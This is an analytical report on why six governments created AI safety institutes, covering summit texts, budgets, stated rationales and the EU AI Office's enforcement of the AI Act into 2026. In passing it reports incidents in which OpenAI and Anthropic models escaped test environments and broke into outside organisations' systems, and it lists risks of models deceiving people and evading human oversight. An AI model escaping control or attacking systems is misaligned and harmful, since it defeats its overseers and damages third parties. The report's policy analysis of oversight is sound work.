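# Why Canada, Japan, Korea, Singapore, France and the EU created AI safety institutes

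## What AI safety institutes are and when these six were created

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly funded body that studies, tests or gives guidance on the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Between January 2024 and January 2025, the European Union, Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and France each set up a similar body. Some officials cited the need to enforce a law, while others cited public trust, exports or weapons. This report uses "rationale" to mean a reason that a government gives for creating or funding such a body, whether or not it had evidence for that reason.

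### What an institute does, and what a regulator does

AI safety institutes do research, evaluate AI models and issue guidance, in very different proportions. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with a cyberattack, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out chains of actions that people would struggle to control, and whether users' prompts could bypass the models' safeguards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes this kind of testing as central to the British, American and Japanese institutes. Institutes do research to improve the tests and find ways to make models safer. They also turn the results into guidance that companies can follow, such as the Japanese institute's guide to red-teaming,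 which means attacking a system to find its weak points. Japan announced early on that its institute would do no research and development of its own and would use tests built by its partners.

The British, American and Japanese institutes could not demand documents, order a company to change a product, or fine it, as a regulator can. The British and American institutes saw unreleased models because companies agreed to show them, although Araujo and colleagues suspect that companies agreed more readily because the institutes were part of government and stricter rules were possible. Araujo and colleagues also see advantages in a small expert body having no regulatory powers, since it avoids much of the procedure and political quarrelling that such powers bring. The Japanese institute's deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, gave a talk on AI regulation in July 2024, and the title slide of Hiramoto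 (平本) (2024), *AIと規制について* ("On AI and Regulation"), carries a note that the institute is not the department in charge of regulation.

The EU AI Office does not fit this description. It builds tests for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products), but it also investigates companies that may have broken the rules on these models. It belongs in the comparison because it represents the EU among the institutes and has an AI safety unit.

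The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 to track the most advanced models. By late 2024 it had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. The American institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Both governments wanted the technical capacity to judge advanced models for themselves, according to TIME, and other countries followed with their own institutes.

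### The summit texts behind them

The six governments had a series of summit texts in common, dating from October 2023 to May 2024, but no treaty obliged any of them to create an institute.

Japan proposed the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies whose meetings the EU also joins. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) issued a statement on AI's opportunities and the management of its risks, in which they welcomed guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes the accompanying code of conduct for developers as voluntary. None of these texts called for new institutes, but AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) begins the Japanese institute's history with the Hiroshima principles, followed by the British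 summit at Bletchley Park in November and Prime Minister Kishida's announcement of the institute in December. The EU also tasked its AI Office with helping to carry out the G7 code. Korea and Singapore do not belong to the G7, so the earliest text common to all six is the one from Bletchley Park.

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published on 1 November. The declaration covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they worried that developers could lose control of models. They promised little about institutions. Their agenda included "developing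 relevant public sector capability and scientific research", but they let each country decide what form this would take.

Ten countries and the EU joined ten AI companies at a smaller meeting on 2 November. All six governments took part, but China did not. According to the chair's summary, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing". This is the closest any of the shared texts comes to a promise to create a testing body, though "depending on their circumstances" weakens it considerably. The participants gave public trust in AI safety as their shared objective and put national security first among the critical domains for testing. Britain, which launched its own institute there, offered to help others build theirs.

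The same eleven participants met again, partly online, at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they supported one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". That wording is broad enough to cover an office in Brussels that enforces a law and a university research centre in Singapore. An annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), covers how these bodies would work together. The signatories would try to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable. Interoperability means that different countries' rules, terms and tests fit together, so that work done for one country can be used in another. The steps "may include" sharing information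 about models, monitoring incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. No signatory committed to spending a given sum, meeting a deadline or even having an institute. The only new thing they envisaged was a network, which they described as a "shared ambition".

The Seoul summit also tied safety to other goals. The Bletchley text had covered the opportunities of AI but was mostly about danger. In the Seoul Declaration the leaders recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", and in the annex they affirmed that "safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". Inclusivity here means that benefits should reach poorer countries and groups, and that AI should serve many languages and cultures. The leaders did not work out how the three goals were linked. They did not settle what a government should do when a safety test delays a product,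 or when a standard that large firms can afford shuts small ones out. This vagueness made the texts easy to sign, and easy to cite afterwards, because a ministry interested mainly in industry and one worried mainly about weapons could both claim to be carrying out what had been agreed at Seoul.

The next day, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU were more specific about severe risks. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes as severe the risks from a model that can give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. It also gives the institutes the job of sharing good practice and evaluation data and collaborating on guidelines for safety testing. The statement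 also covers the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, help for small firms, energy consumption and education.

The Seoul summit did not cause the creation of three of the six institutes, because the EU and Japan had created their bodies three months earlier and Canada had announced its institute in April. Singapore named its institute in the month of the summit. The Korean government, which co-hosted the summit, used it to make its own plan official, according to Yoo (유), Noh (노) and colleagues at Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute. A plausible motive is that, as a host, it wanted to have something to show. France created its institute last, eight months after the summit.

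### The International Network

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a name its members later changed. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which served as chair. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and looked like candidates, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the last place went to Kenya, which had not signed it.

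The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose to work on the risks of synthetic content (text, images and sound that AI generates), the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported more than $11 million in funding for synthetic-content research and presented the findings of a first joint test. In their mission statement (2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations, and the list of founders covers both safety institutes and "government mandated offices". The second phrase was needed because Korea and France joined before they had institutes. Korea's opened a week after the meeting and France's two months after it.

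### The six bodies compared

| Body | Announced | Started | Host and parent ministry | Legal form | Money | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 24 January 2024 | 21 February 2024 | Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology | Part of a Commission department | €46.5m for set-up, from existing staff and programmes | Yes, under the AI Act; the Commission takes the decisions |
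| Japan AI Safety Institute | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency; Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Unit inside a state agency | No figure at launch; later new money: ¥380m (fiscal 2024), ¥8.8bn (fiscal 2025) | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 7 April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Part of the ministry | C$50m, new | No |
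| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre; Infocomm Media Development Authority | Existing research centre with a new title | US$37m from 2022; no figure for the new role | No |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute; Ministry of Science and ICT | – | – | – |
| France, INESIA | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security; Directorate-General for Enterprise | – | – | – |

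The funding figures for the EU, Canada and Singapore come from a survey that Araujo and colleagues finished in October 2024. Korea and France have dashes because the survey does not include Korea, and for France it lists an earlier project, the AI Evaluation Center, with its funding marked "unclear".

Of the sums that governments had allocated to these bodies by then, only Canada's was new money for a new institute. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) staffs the EU's office with officials already in the department and charges its operating costs to the AI budget of the existing Digital Europe Programme. Singapore's US$37 million dates from two years before the centre became a safety institute. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a release from Japan's economy ministry (METI), names thirteen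 ministries and agencies involved in the work but gives no budget. The yen figures come from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) (2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* ("Directions for Strengthening AISI, Draft"), which puts the institute's staff at 31, including people who also hold posts elsewhere. A government that redeploys staff may be as serious as one that votes new funds, but it faces fewer questions from its finance ministry, and the written case for the body tends to be thinner.

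The same Cabinet Office paper sorts the world's institutes into three models. Britain and the United States build testing capacity inside the state. The EU, with France listed beside it in brackets, works through law and market rules. Singapore, Canada and Korea rely on open-source tools and the research community. The paper argues for a larger Japanese institute that would take the best of each model, and its grouping is rough, since France's institute enforces no AI law. Still, it shows that by 2026 Japan's government no longer regarded the institutes as copies of a single design.

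### Six kinds of reason

The reasons that governments gave fall under six heads.

- Enforcing law. A government has binding rules on AI, or is about to have them, and needs people who can test models and investigate breaches.
- Public trust. Public safety work raises trust in AI, trust raises use, and use raises prosperity. Each link can fail while the others hold.
- Interoperability. If partner countries share terms and tests, a company does not have to prove the same thing several times over. A country that stays outside has to live with terms that others chose.
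- Competitiveness. The body helps domestic firms to sell, attracts investment, or lets the country shape international standards to suit its industry.
- National security. The state needs to know what hostile governments or criminals could do with AI, and whether a foreign model hides something harmful.
- Catastrophic risk. AI might cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties from AI-aided weapons or loss of human control over AI systems.

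These categories overlap. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens national security and may also cause a catastrophe, so a passage about such weapons can count under both. The trust and competitiveness arguments often both conclude that the economy will grow, but the trust argument depends on how the public feels about AI. The competitiveness argument can hold regardless of public feeling, for example when an exporter needs a certificate to sell to a foreign buyer.

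### Why one body has several official reasons

Some of the variation comes from the kind of document. The EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, which drafters do in recitals, the numbered clauses at the head of the act. A court can examine these reasons, so drafters keep to purposes that the Union has the power to pursue. In the recitals of the AI Office decision, the Commission wrote of harm "to public interests and fundamental rights that are protected by Union law". It did not use the word "catastrophic", which the EU had endorsed at Bletchley less than three months earlier, but this alone does not show that officials in Brussels had stopped worrying about catastrophe.

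The British government's press release at the end of the Seoul summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, emphasizes what was most newsworthy. It mentions biological and chemical weapons near the top, and innovation and inclusivity in the third of its opening points. Someone who read only the release would think the summit was mainly about weapons, but the ministers' statement it announces has a section for each of the summit's three goals: safety, innovation and inclusivity.

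Civil servants write a minister's briefing note so that the minister can answer questions in parliament or before a committee, so they tend to focus on what the opposition is likely to attack, such as cost, delay and jobs. The note can be franker than a press release about what the government wants from a body, but it is still a set of prepared answers and a poor guide to what anyone privately believes.

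In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ordered a drastic strengthening of the country's AI Safety Institute because unease about AI's safety was growing, and told ministers to leave nothing undone on AI security. A month later the economy ministry set out how the institute would use part of the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. METI (経済産業省) (2026), *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* ("Drastic Strengthening of the AI Safety Institute"), gives the expected result as a rise in private investment in AI. The plan belongs to a programme for research with economic and social value, and its form calls for targets and outcomes, so an economic reason is unsurprising.

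The shift from standards to investment, however, looks like a real change in what the government wanted from the institute, and not only an effect of genre. The ministry had filled in the same form for the same programme a year before, and it then hoped the programme would result in Japan leading the discussion of international standards for AI safety (METI (経済産業省) (2025), *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* ("Survey, Analysis and Dissemination for AI Safety")). Comparing similar documents from different dates gives better evidence of a government's reasons than any single launch text.

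## The EU AI Office as the enforcer of a law

The EU AI Office is the only one of the six bodies that enforces a law, the AI Act. This EU regulation bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others according to their risk, and puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office in January 2024, it had to justify it by an Act that was not yet law. Negotiators had reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, but the member states and the European Parliament still had to adopt the text.

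### The reasons in the founding decision

In the first of the eight recitals, the European Commission wrote that AI brings a "wide array of economic and societal benefits" but can harm public interests and fundamental rights, "depending on the circumstances regarding its specific application and use". That qualification reflects the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021, when the main worry was what people would use AI for, such as screening job applicants. It fits poorly with models that are dangerous because of what they can do, whoever uses them. In the second recital, the Commission gave the policy a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and dealing with the risks of certain uses.

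The Commission first mentioned advanced models in the third recital, where it argued that AI was growing more complex and more widely used, "especially when based on the most advanced models", and that the EU had to move faster towards its 2030 digital targets. It gave both these changes and the wish for faster uptake as reasons to better understand what AI can do, where it is heading and what risks it carries.

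The argument for the office was that the EU needed its own expertise to understand the technology, help enforce the coming Act and help carry out the G7 code of conduct, and that one structure should hold that expertise and play a key role in testing, investigations and enforcement. The Commission put the office inside its own digital department and did not change the powers of national authorities.

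In the last recital, the Commission called for the decision to take effect "as a matter of urgency", ahead of the Act, so that preparations could start at once. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported from the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats that France expressed concern about the timetable because the EU had no official deal on the rules yet.

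None of the eight recitals cites a study, an accident or an estimate of how likely any harm is. The footnotes cite EU laws and policy papers.

### From reasons to tasks

In Article 2 of the decision, the Commission gave the Office the main job of implementing and enforcing the Act. The Office must also do work that has little to do with enforcement, including supporting "the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that add to the EU's competitiveness and growth, working with start-ups and following AI markets.

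Article 3 requires the Office to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for measuring what general-purpose models can do, "in particular for very large general purpose AI models with systemic risks". The Office must also watch for unforeseen risks, respond to alerts from a panel of independent scientists, collect complaints, investigate possible breaches and run evaluations. The recitals, where the Commission gives its reasons, don't use the term "systemic risks" or explain why very large models deserved special attention.

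Article 7 gives the Office diplomatic duties that reflect the "global vocation" mentioned in the fifth recital. The Office promotes the EU's approach to trustworthy AI abroad and helps carry out international agreements. Korea has been receptive, as it has wanted its own rules to be compatible with the Act.

An office that both promotes AI and polices it can face a conflict of interest, because it may have to investigate a company that is also its partner on a project. The EU AI Office separates the two kinds of work into different units. According to the European Commission's description, two of the Office's six units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", enforce the Act. The other four deal with robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

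### Money and people

The Commission set up the Office without asking for new money. It relied on its own staff and on the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund that also pays for supercomputing and cybersecurity projects. In Article 8 of the decision creating the Office, the Commission cites "budgetary constraints" and pays external staff from the programme's administrative budget. A draft amending budget for 2024 from the Council of the EU changes only the remarks on the programme's line for support expenditure.

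Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute the funds and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it had not counted on additional financing in the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027. It expected to need about 100 people and planned to recruit 80 externally and transfer 20 internally, Kroet reported.

The Office passed that number but struggled to fill the posts that mattered most for testing. In May 2025 it still had no lead scientific adviser, although the Commission had advertised the job at the end of 2024 (Euronews, 2025). That autumn, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but that its safety unit still had no head. The Office offered salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000,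 took months to hire, and could employ only EU citizens. The British institute could pay above normal civil-service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical, and had started with more than twice the Office's funding. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the Office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

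The question of capacity came back in 2026, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU was technically able to enforce its rules on such models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered that the Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, and the EU's cybersecurity agency gave further support. Virkkunen's answer did not show that the team was large enough.

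By August 2026 the two enforcement units had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is about half of the Office. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press report (McNeil, 2026), reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people. The European Commission is less firm in its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It estimates about 40 contract posts over 2027, subject to a budget that the EU had still to agree, and reserves the right to postpone or cancel. If it fills all the posts, the two units will have around 110 people, a little over half of what Voss asked for.

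Sixty independent experts advise the Office through its Scientific Panel. By the time enforcement began, the Office had also finally appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

### How the AI Act changed the case

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, gave the Office a stronger justification than the founding decision had. The Commission's first draft did not include general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after generative AI spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal note on the Act. They also added a category of risk that depends on a model's capabilities as well as its uses.

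The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. This definition is wider than catastrophic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate others.

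Recital 110 of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists the dangers lawmakers had in mind. A model might make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might help attackers find and exploit software flaws, or interfere with critical infrastructure through the tools it controls. It might also copy itself, train other models or escape human control. The list also covers major accidents, harm to democratic processes, bias and disinformation. The law that the Office enforces therefore includes catastrophic risks, which the Commission had left out of its reasons in January 2024, alongside much more ordinary ones.

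Article 64 then legally required the Commission to develop the EU's expertise and capabilities in AI through the Office, and required member states to help the Office carry out its tasks. In the founding decision, the Commission had only asserted that such expertise was necessary.

### From systemic risk to duties for companies

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Recital 114, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, adds that providers should run the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and document attempts to make it misbehave.

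The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in July 2025, gives the details. According to the Commission, providers can rely on its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, to meet these duties. Under the chapter's first commitment, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", a document that sets out how it will manage systemic risk. For each model, the company then identifies the risks, tests for them, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, adds safeguards, and sends the Office a report. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

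The company proposes the level of risk at which it would stop. The official who receives its report has to judge whether that level is sensible and whether the tests could have detected the danger. This is probably the best practical argument for having AI researchers in the Office, since a lawyer could check that the company had filed a report but could hardly tell whether an evaluation was any good.

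Signing is voluntary. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had indicated that non-signers could expect more scrutiny. Transformer counted 27 signatories by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### The powers and their use since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models and obtain access to them (Article 92), and order companies to reduce a risk or take a model off the market (Article 93). It can also impose fines (Article 101) of up to €15 million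 or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

An implementing regulation setting out the detailed procedure took effect about a week later, on 10 August. The regulation, which Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, covers the technical means by which companies must give access to a model, how independent experts are chosen, and a company's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

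The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. By number of companies, the first round of enforcement may have been as much about copyright as about danger. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, and the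 company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

The AI Office's first serious test came from incidents that happened before its enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post (Gao (高雅), 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act. Both accounts may be true if the notice came after the blog post.

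The Commission's language grew tougher in the autumn. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). On 14 October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

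By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not publicly taken the matter further. Bloomberg had reported that it was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission considers AI agents covered by its rules, but these agents escaped during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112*, excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The recitals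 partly support that reading, because lawmakers wrote that systemic risk can arise along a model's "entire lifecycle" and wanted evaluations before release. A duty to test a model before release would mean little if the law did not cover the tests at all. But a recital cannot override an article, and the exclusion is a real obstacle where a company had never released the model.

The EU can handle some AI cases without the AI Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the platform X over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok, under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That law applied because the images were appearing on a large platform, so it gives the Commission much less power over a laboratory whose model escapes from a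 test.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While the Office was preparing to enforce the Act, the EU was postponing part of it. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law meant to simplify how the Act works in practice, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus delays the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment, so that the necessary standards and support are ready first (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown.

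It did not change the date when enforcement begins for general-purpose models. This reversed the priorities of the 2021 proposal, which focused on high-risk uses and did not include general-purpose models.

The member states also argued over how much power the Office should have. The Commission had wanted to centralise much of the supervision there, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft in which national governments tried to limit this. By August 2026 the Office supervised AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, along with systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, and many were not ready. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao, only eight member states had reported a single contact point for market supervision by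 March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### How far a legal duty justifies the Office

The EU had a good reason to create the AI Office: it had decided that companies must test their most capable models and report the results, and someone had to read the reports and repeat some of the tests. A central office also makes sense because the few companies concerned sell throughout the EU, and 27 national teams would have competed for the same scarce experts. These reasons hold even if the public does not come to trust AI and European exporters gain no customers.

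The decision that founded the AI Office does not explain why the EU needed the rules. It gives no evidence that advanced models are dangerous and refers instead to the coming Act. Recital 110 of the Act attributes its list of dangers to what "international approaches have so far identified", without naming any of those approaches. The recital's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed. The EU was in effect relying on a concern that it had helped to put into a negotiated summit text. The concern may have been well founded, but the declaration is evidence of what governments agreed on and does not measure the danger.

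In 2026, AI systems escaped their developers' control and attacked outside organisations. These incidents make the lawmakers look more prescient than the recital's sourcing would suggest, though they were far smaller than the mass-casualty harms on the list. The Office was created two years earlier, so the incidents cannot have been a reason for creating it.

Because the case for the Office rests on a law, the Office also depends on the people who can change that law. The Omnibus delayed a large part of the Act by twelve to sixteen months, and another amendment could delay the rules on general-purpose models. Perhaps for that reason, the Commission has not relied on legal duty alone. Virkkunen also made a claim about how the public will react when she announced the start of enforcement, calling it a step towards AI that people and businesses "can understand and trust".

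## Canada's case that safety research builds trust and adoption

Canada also planned to pass an AI law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in Parliament in June 2022, and on the same day in April 2024 it announced funding to enforce the Act and funding for a safety institute. The institute opened in November 2024. The bill lapsed in January 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Key Takeaways for Businesses and AI Stakeholders*, which left the institute with no law to support. The government still had the economic argument that safety research would increase trust in AI and therefore its use.

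### C$50 million in a package of C$2.4 billion

On 7 April 2024 the Prime Minister of Canada, then Justin Trudeau, announced the AI measures in the coming budget.

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the package |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | C$2,000m | 83% |
| AI start-ups and adoption, through regional development agencies | C$200m | 8% |
| Help for small and medium-sized firms to build and use AI | C$100m | 4% |
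| Training for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | C$50m | 2% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | 2% |
| Enforcement of the AI and Data Act | C$5.1m | 0.2% |

Computing received 40 times as much as the institute, and the two programmes for start-ups and smaller firms together received six times as much. These differences are a poor measure of how much the government cared about safety, because supercomputers cost far more than researchers. The institute's money covers five years from 2024–25, according to the budget text in Librarianship.ca's *Highlights from Budget 2024* (2024), so it averages C$10 million a year. That is enough to pay for a good research programme, but probably not for a large team that tests every major model.

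Trudeau's speech that day presented the measures in order of their funding. The transcript, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Securing Canada’s AI advantage*, began with jobs and productivity, with the example of a crane company that uses AI to send the right equipment to the right site. He then covered computing, adoption and, "third", the institute. He acknowledged "many fears with regard to AI around the world" but did not say what they were.

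His finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, came closer to giving a reason. In the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister on securing Canada’s AI advantage* (2024), she told an audience at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, that the other investments would succeed only if people used AI safely and responsibly, so the government was spending C$50 million on an institute. She did not mention trust, but she treated safety as a condition for economic success.

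### "Advanced or nefarious"

In its 7 April release, Trudeau's office wrote that the institute would help Canada protect itself against the risks of "advanced or nefarious AI systems, including to specific communities". By 16 April, when Freeland presented the budget, "advanced or nefarious" had become "advanced and generative", and Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024* records the same wording. When Trudeau promoted the package again at a youth summit in Montréal in September 2024, his office reused the April sentence almost word for word but referred only to "advanced AI systems".

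This change in wording may not mean much. Freeland had spoken of "advanced AI systems" the same day Trudeau's office wrote "nefarious", so the government may never have settled on the word. "Nefarious" is also an odd word for software, since any wickedness is normally the user's. And the government kept talking about malicious use, which was the first thing it mentioned when it launched the institute in November.

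The word "generative" in the budget could have mattered more because it covers everyday chatbots and image generators, most of which are far from the frontier. An institute responsible for all of them would have a much wider job than one that studies only the most capable models. By September officials had dropped this word too, and had described the institute's subject in three different ways in less than six months.

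### The argument at the launch

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) made the fullest case up to that point that safety research builds trust and adoption.

The government began its case by writing that unnamed experts were highlighting the potential misuse of AI in "disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference". It said the institute would draw on Canadian researchers to understand the risks of advanced AI and develop measures against them. This work would help ensure safety and build trust, which would "secure Canada’s AI advantage today and for generations to come". The government then gave a long list of economic facts, including 140,000 AI professionals and C$8.6 billion in venture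 capital in 2022.

Champagne told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that users "need to feel that this new technology is safe and secure". On this reasoning, the institute would help to build trust, which would encourage adoption and so raise productivity.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from research to safer products. The institute can publish better ways to test models or detect fake videos, but it cannot make companies use them. In the launch release, the government listed the AI and Data Act, which might have filled this gap, as part of the same strategy, but the bill died two months later.

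The three harms in the release also don't match the kind of trust the government wanted. Propagandists, hackers and foreign states commit those harms, while adoption depends on whether people like dentists and farmers trust a product enough to buy it. Research that makes it harder to interfere in elections is useful, but it gives a dentist little reason to let AI write letters to patients. She probably wants to know whether the product makes mistakes and where her patients' data go.

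The government also seems to have been unsure whether trust or adoption comes first. In the release it wrote of "fostering greater trust in AI through its responsible adoption", which implies that people come to trust AI by using it. Champagne instead described trust as leading to adoption. Both can be true, since people may try a tool cautiously and trust it more as it works. But if trust mostly follows use, then training and subsidies would build more trust than a safety institute would.

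In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal researcher and pioneer of modern AI, argued instead that frontier models were developing so fast that substantial investment in safety research was essential, and that these models needed "robust safety guarantees". He also expected economic benefits, but his argument for the research did not depend on whether the public trusted AI.

### Two streams of research

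The institute is a small office inside the federal innovation department, and most of its research happens elsewhere. The office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners.

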